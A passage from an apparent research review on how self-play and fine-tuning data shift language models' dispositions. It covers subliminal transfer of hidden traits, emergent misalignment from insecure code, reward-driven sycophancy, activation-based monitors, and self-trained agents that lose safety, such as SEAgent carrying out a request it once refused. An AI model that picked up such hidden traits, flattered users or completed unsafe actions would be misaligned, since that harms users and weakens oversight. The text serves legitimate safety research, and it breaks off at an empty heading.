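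The share of proposed tasks that entered training was the easiest number to misread, because it could be very low in a healthy run. In the best run, with no leak, it fell to about 0.7% late in training, while accuracy was still at its highest. The low share did limit further progress. In the run with correctness rewards and a strict gate, learning was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed as the solver relied on old tasks, and stopped after about 440. The share stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20% and rose only in runs that were collapsing.

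Pu and colleagues attribute the rise to the solver. They write that tasks must be suitably hard for the solver as well as valid, and that more tasks are suitably hard for a solver that is getting worse. A growing supply of usable tasks can therefore be a sign that the solver is declining. Interpreting the share requires separate counts of tasks that fail because they are invalid and tasks that fail because they are too easy or too hard.

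## Fine-tuning experiments on content and dispositions

A model's accuracy and variety reveal little about its preferences or honesty. The best evidence about these traits comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a chosen dataset. If two datasets differ in only one respect, comparing the resulting models shows whether that difference affects their dispositions.

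Nearly all of these experiments use fixed datasets, with no proposer, gate or second round. The model also usually learns by imitating the answers in the data, whereas R-Zero's solver writes its own answers and learns from rewards. The effects may therefore differ in size in self-play. But if two datasets with nearly the same content change dispositions differently, no measure of that content can reliably predict the outcome, whether or not a loop produced the data. The results apply most directly to loops that train a model to reproduce its own selected answers, such as the simple loop that Liu, Dong and colleagues analyzed.

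### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction. Students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Code and written solutions to math problems also transmitted preferences. Broadly misaligned teachers, meaning those with harmful or deceptive tendencies, passed these tendencies on through number lists, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee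 and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer on seven further kinds of task.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that may explain the effect. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the subject of the data. A simplified version shows why. Let f(x, θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A gradient step of size η that reduces half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

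Δ = η JᵀJδ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ·Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The input affects the size of the overlap but can't make it negative, so lists of numbers can work as well as essays about owls. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs don't differ by Jδ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers only one small training step, and a slight change in weights may not affect behavior. It also assumes that the trait comes from a change in the teacher's weights, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instruction. Egan and colleagues cite later work that may explain this case. Blank and colleagues found that adding a fixed direction to the student's internal activations reproduces most of the change in preference, so training may teach the student to act as if the instruction were present.

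Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition on small Pythia and OLMo models. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. The table shows how many of the other students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

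| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

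All six rates were far above chance. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate typical transfer. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base model, but sharing one makes the effect much larger. In both R-Zero and Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver start from the same base model.

To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced each number with a random draw from the distribution of the biased teacher's first numbers, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on earlier numbers. The new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. Part of the signal can therefore be a simple difference in number frequencies. A histogram could detect this difference, but would not show that it was related to animals.

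### Paraphrases with the same meaning

Unlike self-generated tasks, lists of numbers have almost no subject matter. Gisler and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student to test whether a preference can pass through ordinary sentences whose meaning stays fixed. A teacher instructed to love a particular animal and a neutral teacher without that instruction paraphrased the same 1,000 sentences. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness and removed any that scored 0.95 or less. For sentences unrelated to animals, a keyword filter also removed references to the trait. Each student then trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

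When trained on unrelated sentences, students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 3 points each for elephants and wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers then asked the teachers to faithfully paraphrase sentences that contradicted the preference, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The dolphin-loving teacher's student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the neutral teacher's student, and the corresponding gain for eagles was 12.8 points. A check by another model and by hand found softened or reversed sentiment in only 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones, so a softer tone is unlikely to explain these gains.

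The neutral teacher rules out another explanation, that frequent mentions of dolphins made the student choose them more often. After training on neutral paraphrases of the anti-dolphin sentences, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference within the range of chance.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each condition has 50 questions with 200 answers each, apparently from one trained model, so the tests capture variation between questions but not between training runs. The effects for dolphins and eagles are unlikely to be flukes, because they are large and appear with both kinds of sentence. The evidence for the other animals is much weaker.

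### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so results with its models can't show whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested this on open models. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices B and A that change it to

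W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α scales the change and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely.

With 10,000 number lists per dataset, transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, while the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA settings and is too fragile to transmit traits reliably.

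The effect also depended strongly on context. Students trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that names the model and its maker, answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent. Applying the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer with one shared rate, but when they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as rank increased.

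Their results still fit Nief and colleagues' negative finding on full fine-tuning with small datasets. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 different lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating lists did not substitute for adding new ones, since high-rank students preferred cats less after 40 passes through 10,000 lists than after two passes through 25,800.

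Feng and colleagues suggest that acquiring the preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's data, while memorizing separate lists takes more freedom. Low ranks restrict that freedom, and more data makes memorizing harder. Consistent with this, penalizing large weights brought rank-256 students to about the level of an ordinary rank-8 student. However, the paper reports each rank at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so the figures show what can happen under favorable settings.

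Other results also suggest that the transfer is not purely an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's trait fell only from 3.87 at LoRA rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256 when students trained on 100,000 lists. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher still generated cats more often than the original model did.

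"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word, but the practical point about small datasets still holds. The dependence on context also holds, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training. R-Zero generates 8,000 questions per iteration. The number-list results suggest that hidden transfer would be weak over the first few iterations if a loop of that size trained all of its weights by imitation. How reward-based training would change this is unknown.

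### Selection and related traits

A trait can also pass from one model to another without any newly generated data. In logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) that Feng and colleagues also tested, the researcher starts with an existing collection of prompts p, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Each pair of answers gets a score for how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", increases a model's preference for r⁺:

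w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

where π is the model's probability of an answer. If the instruction doubles the probability of r⁺ and leaves r⁻ unchanged, w is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the preference, although nobody wrote a word of the data for that purpose.

This result matters for self-play because a gate also selects tasks. R-Zero's gate selects by agreement, which is very different from w, and no experiment has shown that it transmits traits. But the trait in this result came from the choice of examples, so checking each task separately is not enough.

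The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this with a matrix. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, each entry is

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log[ p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ]

where p_before and p_after are the student's probabilities before and after training. They used sets of 30 colors, animals or cities and ran 30 combinations of model, data type and training method. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

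The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, compared with the 30 expected if all 30 candidates were equally likely to do so. In the other 678 cases, some other trait gained more. In 508 of those, at least one of the traits that gained more belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar color. Testing a student only for its teacher's exact trait would therefore underestimate how much its preferences had changed.

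Zhao and Zhong also compared how different instructions changed the teacher's choice of numbers or other symbols. Transfer between two traits tended to be stronger when their instructions changed these choices in similar ways, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72 in twelve settings. So the data contain information about the trait, but this measure requires the teacher's probabilities with and without each candidate instruction, which a text embedding of the finished lists would not include.

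### Insecure code and its controls

Narrow training can also have broad effects without hidden signals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

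Two control datasets help isolate the cause. One had the same requests with secure answers. The other had the same insecure answers, but the user asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose gave the model an explanation for the insecure code that did not involve bad intentions.

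This effect does not depend on low-rank training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which it appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with full fine-tuning as well as with a single rank-1 adapter.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching version could still cause misalignment. When they trained GPT-4.1 on it and asked questions that imitated the training requests, including a statement that the answer was for a class, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none on the standard questions. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both tests, and GPT-4o showed very little of the effect. The stated purpose therefore reduced the misalignment in GPT-4.1 and mostly confined it to questions that resembled the training requests.

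Small changes to the instructions can also have a larger effect than their wording suggests. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt to every insecure-code example and left the answers unchanged. One prompt told the model that its code often contained a subtle error. A placebo prompt had the same opening and closing sentences but told the model that users often asked for code. Only the prompt about errors prevented broad misalignment when the researchers later tested the model without the prompt.

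Training on harmless answers can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. It gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a control model trained on popular tastes did not. The training answers contained nothing that a safety filter is meant to reject.

One experiment comes closer to self-play because the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction still present. When they tested it with that instruction, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's falsehoods. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment that similarly worded instructions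 had triggered. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a comparable benefit, but Qwen3-32B did not. R-Zero's solver also trains on many wrong answers, but these are the answers it gives most often, not deliberate lies. No one has tested whether they affect its honesty.

### What an embedding can and cannot predict

None of these experiments calculated the distances between task sets from earlier, but their designs show what some of the results would be.

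| Training sets | Prompts | Answers | Measured dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure and secure code | Identical | Flawed or sound code | Broad misalignment only after insecure code |
| Insecure code, with and without a teaching purpose | Different purpose | Identical | Broad misalignment on standard tests only without the purpose |
| Paraphrases by a dolphin-loving and a neutral teacher | Nearly the same sentences | Nearly the same meaning | 18 to 19 points more preference for dolphins |

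If "tasks" means the prompts alone, the centroid shift, Fréchet distance and MMD between the insecure and secure sets would all be zero, and a classifier could separate the sets no better than chance. Embedding the answers as well might reveal the security flaws, but the teaching version has the same answers as the insecure set and differs only in the purpose given in the prompt. R-Diverse's skill-aware embeddings are designed to discard that kind of framing.

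A more sensitive text encoder would probably detect the stated purpose, but it would also detect many harmless additions, such as a request to use shorter variable names. The placebo in Tan and colleagues' experiment shows that two prompts can share most of their words and have very different effects. The effect depends on what a change implies about the model's behavior, and a distance measures only how much the text has changed.

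Embeddings can still help predict where misalignment will appear, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded the base model's internal activations for 822 test prompts that had plausible harmful answers, and measured the distance from each prompt to the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

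The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model layer with the best result, and both choices tend to raise the correlation. More importantly, the distance can't predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all. The insecure and secure code datasets have the same prompts and therefore the same average, so every test prompt is equally far from both. Yet only the insecure dataset causes broad misalignment.

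Format matters too. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the underlying content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A proposer that switches from word problems to programs might therefore change how strongly its tasks affect dispositions, even if the tasks require the same skills.

### Large changes in content without a measured change

The control groups best illustrate the opposite case, in which datasets differ in content but lead to similarly low misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on secure code and, separately, on ordinary helpful conversations. These datasets differ in topic, format and vocabulary, so almost any content measure would place them far apart. Yet misalignment on the standard questions was near zero after secure code and no higher than 2.1% after the conversations. Tan and colleagues also found no broad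 misalignment after training on popular tastes in art and music.

The anti-dolphin sentences are a stricter test because their content bears directly on the disposition. Training on thousands of faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins barely changed the preference for dolphins when the teacher was neutral. Gisler and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is a mechanical task, which may do little to change a model's own opinions. Training a model to state the same insults as its own views might have a different result.

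A general decline in a model's abilities does not necessarily change its measured preference. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, longer training made students worse at predicting ordinary text whether or not their teacher had a preference, but only the students of biased teachers acquired the preference.

These results are reassuring only about the dispositions the researchers tested. A model that shows no change in misalignment or in its favorite animal may still have become more inclined to flatter users or to present guesses as facts. Tests can also miss rare behavior. The standard misalignment test collects 100 answers to each of eight questions, so a model that gives a misaligned answer once in 1,000 times would give none in about 45% of tests.

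None of these experiments changed difficulty alone, which is the shift that a self-play curriculum is meant to produce. Secure code, for example, differs from conversation in more than difficulty. Researchers could test the effect of difficulty directly by training fresh copies of one model on R-Diverse's first and fifth task sets, with verified answers and equal numbers of questions, and then comparing the copies' dispositions. The fifth set is clearly harder, so no difference would be good evidence that this kind of drift is harmless. Dineen and colleagues trained fresh models on saved question sets, but measured only their mathematical accuracy.

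### False alarms and misses

An alarm based on the distance between prompts would get several of these cases wrong. To catch the difference between insecure and secure code, it would need a threshold of zero, so it would go off at every iteration. With any higher threshold, it would miss that difference but could still go off when a proposer moved from ordinary conversation to secure code. Comparing the answers as well would help distinguish insecure from secure code, but it would not help with faithful paraphrases, where the relevant differences in wording have no obvious connection to the trait.

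Misses are also likely when only a few tasks change. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing 5% insecure code into ordinary conversations caused misalignment when the test asked for answers as Python strings. Replacing 5% of a task set with a new kind of task gives a total variation of 0.05, a third of that for the harmless shift to algebra in the earlier example. With 400 held-out tasks, even a perfect classifier would detect the replacement only about a quarter of the time.

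General tests of dispositions can also miss such cases. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With the Python format, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

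Content measures can still help choose what to test. The misaligned answers in these experiments appeared mainly on prompts that resembled the training data, in line with the distances that Li, Dai and colleagues measured. If a proposer starts writing a new kind of task, tests of the model's dispositions should include questions with the same subject and format as the new tasks, along with a fixed set of questions used in every iteration.

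## Tracing a shift to its cause and testing for changed dispositions

The admitted tasks can change while the proposer stays the same, as in the earlier multiplication example. An experiment with saved checkpoints can separate the proposer's contribution to a shift from the gate's.

### The swap test

The swap test uses a proposer and a gate from an early iteration and another pair from a later one. Each proposer writes a set of tasks, and each set goes through both gates. In R-Zero, the gate always keeps tasks with agreement rates between 0.3 and 0.7, so the two gates differ only in whether those rates are computed from the old solver's answers or the new solver's.

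Suppose probability questions rise from 10% to 19% of the admitted tasks, and the four combinations give these shares:

| | Old gate | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| Old proposer | 10% | 17% |
| New proposer | 12% | 19% |

Replacing the proposer first raises the share from 10% to 12%, and then replacing the gate raises it to 19%. In the opposite order, the gate raises it from 10% to 17%, and the proposer adds the last 2 points. The proposer accounts for 2 points and the gate for 7 in either order, so most of the shift would have happened with the old proposer.

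The two orders agree here, but they can differ. If the old proposer with the new gate had given 14%, the proposer would explain 2 points when replaced first and 5 when replaced second. Averaging the two orders would assign 3.5 points to the proposer and 5.5 to the gate. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and using it is only a convention. Three of the nine points would appear only when both parts change, and the average splits them evenly between the two. Reporting all four shares lets readers see this interaction.

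Detecting small effects requires large samples. With 1,000 admitted tasks in each of the four cells, the proposer's estimated effect of 2 points would have a standard error of about 1.1 points if the cells were independent. Sending the same tasks through both gates makes the estimate of the gate's effect more precise and the estimate of the proposer's effect less precise. Running the old proposer through the old gate a second time shows how much the shares vary by chance. For full R-Zero pools, the two mixed combinations of proposer and gate require 160,000 extra answers.

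The proposer's prompt also has to stay the same, because example tasks can change what a model writes without any change in its weights. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of giving a proposer example tasks and found that using a whole dataset as examples produced the most varied queries, with a Vendi score of 29.1. The best model without examples scored 12.0. Absolute Zero shows the proposer past tasks from its buffer, and Zhao and colleagues found that replacing these examples with a fixed prompt lowered the average mathematics score from 38.4 to 33.1. A swap test for such a loop should give both proposers the same examples or treat the buffer as a third component. Adding a third component makes eight combinations and six possible swap orders.

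### What the swap test leaves open

The proposer's 2 points don't show that it has acquired a preference for probability. The new proposer learned from rewards that depended on the solver's answers, so it may have found that probability questions were the right difficulty. One could check this by retraining the old proposer twice from the same weights, once against each solver, and comparing the tasks the two resulting proposers generate.

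The gate's 7 points are also ambiguous. The new solver may have improved at probability, so questions that once produced scattered answers now fall in the admitted range. Or it may have become less consistent on questions it used to answer reliably. Verified answers to a few hundred of the questions would show whether the solver improved or declined.

The swap test has another limit in Absolute Zero, where the gate only checks whether a program runs properly and so is the same in every iteration. The test would attribute the entire shift to the proposer and its examples, even if the solver's progress had caused it through the reward.

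### Traits selected without being rewarded

Training can also strengthen a tendency that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s score how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average trait level T then changes by

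T_after − T_before = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where the averages are over answers from the model before the step. The last equality holds because ω averages 1. For example, suppose 20% of answers follow a user's suggestion. If a step makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and the share rises to 24%.

This is the selection term of the Price equation. The second term, transmission, accounts for changes in the score of the same answer, which can occur when s measures the model's internal activity. The transmission term is zero if s depends only on the text.

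Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The suggestion was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the questions, depending on the run. The underlying problems were the same, and a control run had no suggestions. They then tested the model on 512 fixed questions, each shown with two different wrong suggestions. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the suggestion named it.

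After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The effect was close to zero in the control and in models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time. This fits the incentives, because with four options a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, while one that is right half the time may be more accurate than a weak model's arithmetic.

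Most measures of the task set would have missed the cause. The problems and the form of the suggestions were the same in all five conditions with suggestions, so topic shares and text embeddings would barely differ. The conditions differed in how often the suggested letter matched the correct answer, and an encoder would have to do the arithmetic to detect that. The experiment used rewards instead of imitation, so it resembles R-Zero more than most fine-tuning studies do. But it tested only suggestions about arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the models became more flattering in general.

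The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes at the end of training. Because the equation is a mathematical identity, this match shows that the sampling worked, not that the equation can predict what further training will do. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for past changes.

The same calculation works for a proposer. Let s be 1 for a probability question and 0 for any other. We can then estimate the shift without generating new tasks, by taking tasks the old proposer wrote and comparing each one's probability under the two proposers. The estimate becomes unreliable once the proposers differ a lot, because kinds of question missing from the old sample can't contribute to it.

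### Scoring data by the model's own activations

Embeddings come from a separate encoder, which may not capture features that influence the model in training. Persona vectors use the model's own internal activations instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the method to Chen and colleagues and explains that it starts from a plain-language description of a trait, then looks for the corresponding direction in the model's activations.

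*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a detailed version. For each trait, five system prompts encourage the behavior and five discourage it. Each prompt is combined with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations per side, all recorded just before the model begins its answer. The trait direction is the normalized difference between the two averages:

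v = (ā₊ − ā₋) / ‖ā₊ − ā₋‖

The researchers choose a layer by adding candidate directions to the model's activations and checking how strongly the output changes while remaining coherent. They then track the model through fine-tuning by projecting its average activation at each checkpoint onto the direction v.

A dataset can receive a similar score before any training. Its projection difference compares the dataset's answers yᵢ with the answers yᵢ′ that the untrained model gives to the same prompts xᵢ:

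ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′) ] · v

where a is the model's average activation over an answer. A positive value means that the dataset's answers lie further along the trait direction than the model's own. If v is (0.6, 0.8), an average difference of (0.5, 0) scores 0.3, while (0.8, −0.6) scores zero even though it is twice as large. Each direction can therefore detect only its own trait.

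In principle, this measure could handle some of the cases where text embeddings fail. The activations for an answer depend on the prompt before it, so the same insecure code might score differently depending on whether the prompt states a teaching purpose.

Self-play needs a different comparison, however. R-Zero's solver trains on answers it has just written, so the dataset's answers and the model's own come from the same source, and ΔP would be close to zero. The reward makes some of those answers more likely, so a better measure is the covariance between an answer's reward and its projection onto v, which shows whether training favors answers with the trait.

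Soubki and colleagues tried something similar with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate components. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K word problems and tracked 15 features. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, those that correlated negatively became less active, and five uncorrelated ones stayed near their starting level overall. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, so checking only at the end of an iteration could miss when it occurred. They froze the lower layers to keep the features comparable. In a normal run those layers also change, so a fixed direction may gradually stop representing the same feature.

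General effects of fine-tuning can also look like a change in a trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 models, each fine-tuned for a different trait, with their common base model. Every model's average activation shifted partly in a shared direction, and this shared part made up about half the length of each shift. Once it was removed, the directions for traits with opposite effects on behavior, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those of random pairs. These directions came from fine-tuned models instead of contrasting prompts, so the result may not fully apply to persona vectors. But it is a good reason for comparing any movement along v with that of a model trained on neutral data.

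Direct measurements of behavior need the same control. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of naming particular animals changed during fine-tuning even when the data came from a teacher with no preference. Some probabilities rose, others fell, and some spiked briefly. More common preferences fluctuated more. For data with written-out reasoning, the fitted slope implies that the standard deviation is about 3.7 percentage points larger for a preference that starts at 50% than for a very rare one. For number lists, the difference is 0.7 points.

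### Searching for an unknown trait

Persona vectors require someone to name the trait first. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, looks for a hidden trait without needing a name or a test for it. It assumes that a teacher model leaves the same trace in everything it writes, while the skills in its data differ between tasks.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Have one teacher write datasets for m different tasks.
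2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset, and record the change in weights, Δⱼ.
3. Calculate the average change, Δ̄, and the matrix S of variances and covariances between the changes.
4. Estimate the trait direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.
5. Change the model's weights along this direction by increasing amounts and look for what changes in its answers.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the change varies more across datasets. Suppose three fine-tuned copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 3, 6 and 9 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.02 and 6. Because the two sets of movements are uncorrelated, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 50 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimate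 points almost entirely along the trait direction.

Egan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten kinds of data, including number lists, lists of names, code and news summaries. They instructed the teachers to prefer a certain animal. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a model trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount of that direction eliminated the learned preference and preserved performance on the task. This worked, for example, with owls and butterflies on five different tasks.

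With much larger changes, the models began to name the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Someone who didn't already know which animal it was could have identified it this way. The usable range was narrow, because still larger changes made the output incoherent. These changes also push the weights in the reverse direction, yet the animal appeared in answers about both favorite and least favorite animals. The test is therefore better at revealing the subject of the hidden trait than at showing whether the model likes or dislikes it.

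STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues recommend it for screening, followed by inspection. Their experiments covered one model, low-rank fine-tuning, and animal preferences that came from the same instruction for every task.

The method would need adapting for a self-play loop. It can't use the weight changes from successive iterations, because each iteration starts from different weights and uses a different proposer. Instead, a single saved checkpoint could write several kinds of task with answers, and a fresh copy of the base model could train on each kind. The method also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. This is doubtful when the loop rewards agreement, because a habit such as always giving the most obvious answer could itself earn rewards. An answer format shared across the datasets could also be mistaken for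 the trait.

### Safety tests before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested the behavior of self-training systems directly by comparing four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Three benchmarks measured how often responses to harmful requests were safe. For the two coding models, a fourth measured how often they refused to write malicious programs.

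| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

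All 14 scores fell. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since HarmBench has only 400 requests and HEx-PHI only 300. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, so its drops of 6 to 9 points are far too large to be due to chance. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller code model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps with the two 7B models and measured safety on HarmBench every ten steps. It declined gradually. They note that this happened even though the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful content would not have prevented it. Additional safety training raised the 7B base model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

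The results leave two questions about the cause. First, the comparison has no control model that trained equally long on ordinary coding tasks, so any reinforcement learning on code might have had the same effect. Second, all four starting models were base models, which have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Some of their early "safe" responses may have been too confused to be useful. If so, a model that became better at following instructions would score as less safe without becoming more willing to cause harm. Reading the early safe responses would show how many were clear refusals.

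Two other systems are less open to the second objection. AgentGen trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on planning tasks in model-generated environments, and its safety score also fell. SEAgent operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. After self-training, its overall rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and it carried out a request it had previously refused, to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers.

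SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHAs. Judging from the percentages, the categories were probably small and not always the same size before and after, so the overall rise is more reliable than the differences between categories.

Shao and colleagues' safety tables don't include the drift, difficulty or diversity of the training tasks, so we can't tell from them whether safety fell fastest when the tasks changed most. Studies that do measure the tasks tend not to measure dispositions. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which also uses Absolute Zero, examines how task difficulty and the randomness of the model's output change, but none of its five research questions concerns dispositions. Zhao and colleagues measured the complexity and diversity of Absolute Zero's tasks, but they present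 the remark about outsmarting humans as one of several worrying instances, without a rate or a baseline. That remark came from a Llama model, whereas Shao and colleagues tested only the Qwen versions.

Recording both kinds of measurement in one run would be fairly easy. The 200-step experiment already produced a safety score at 20 points, and the tasks from the same steps would supply the other measurements. A single run could still show only that the two changed together. Several runs with different rewards or gates would give better evidence about the cause.

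### Changes that are not in the weights

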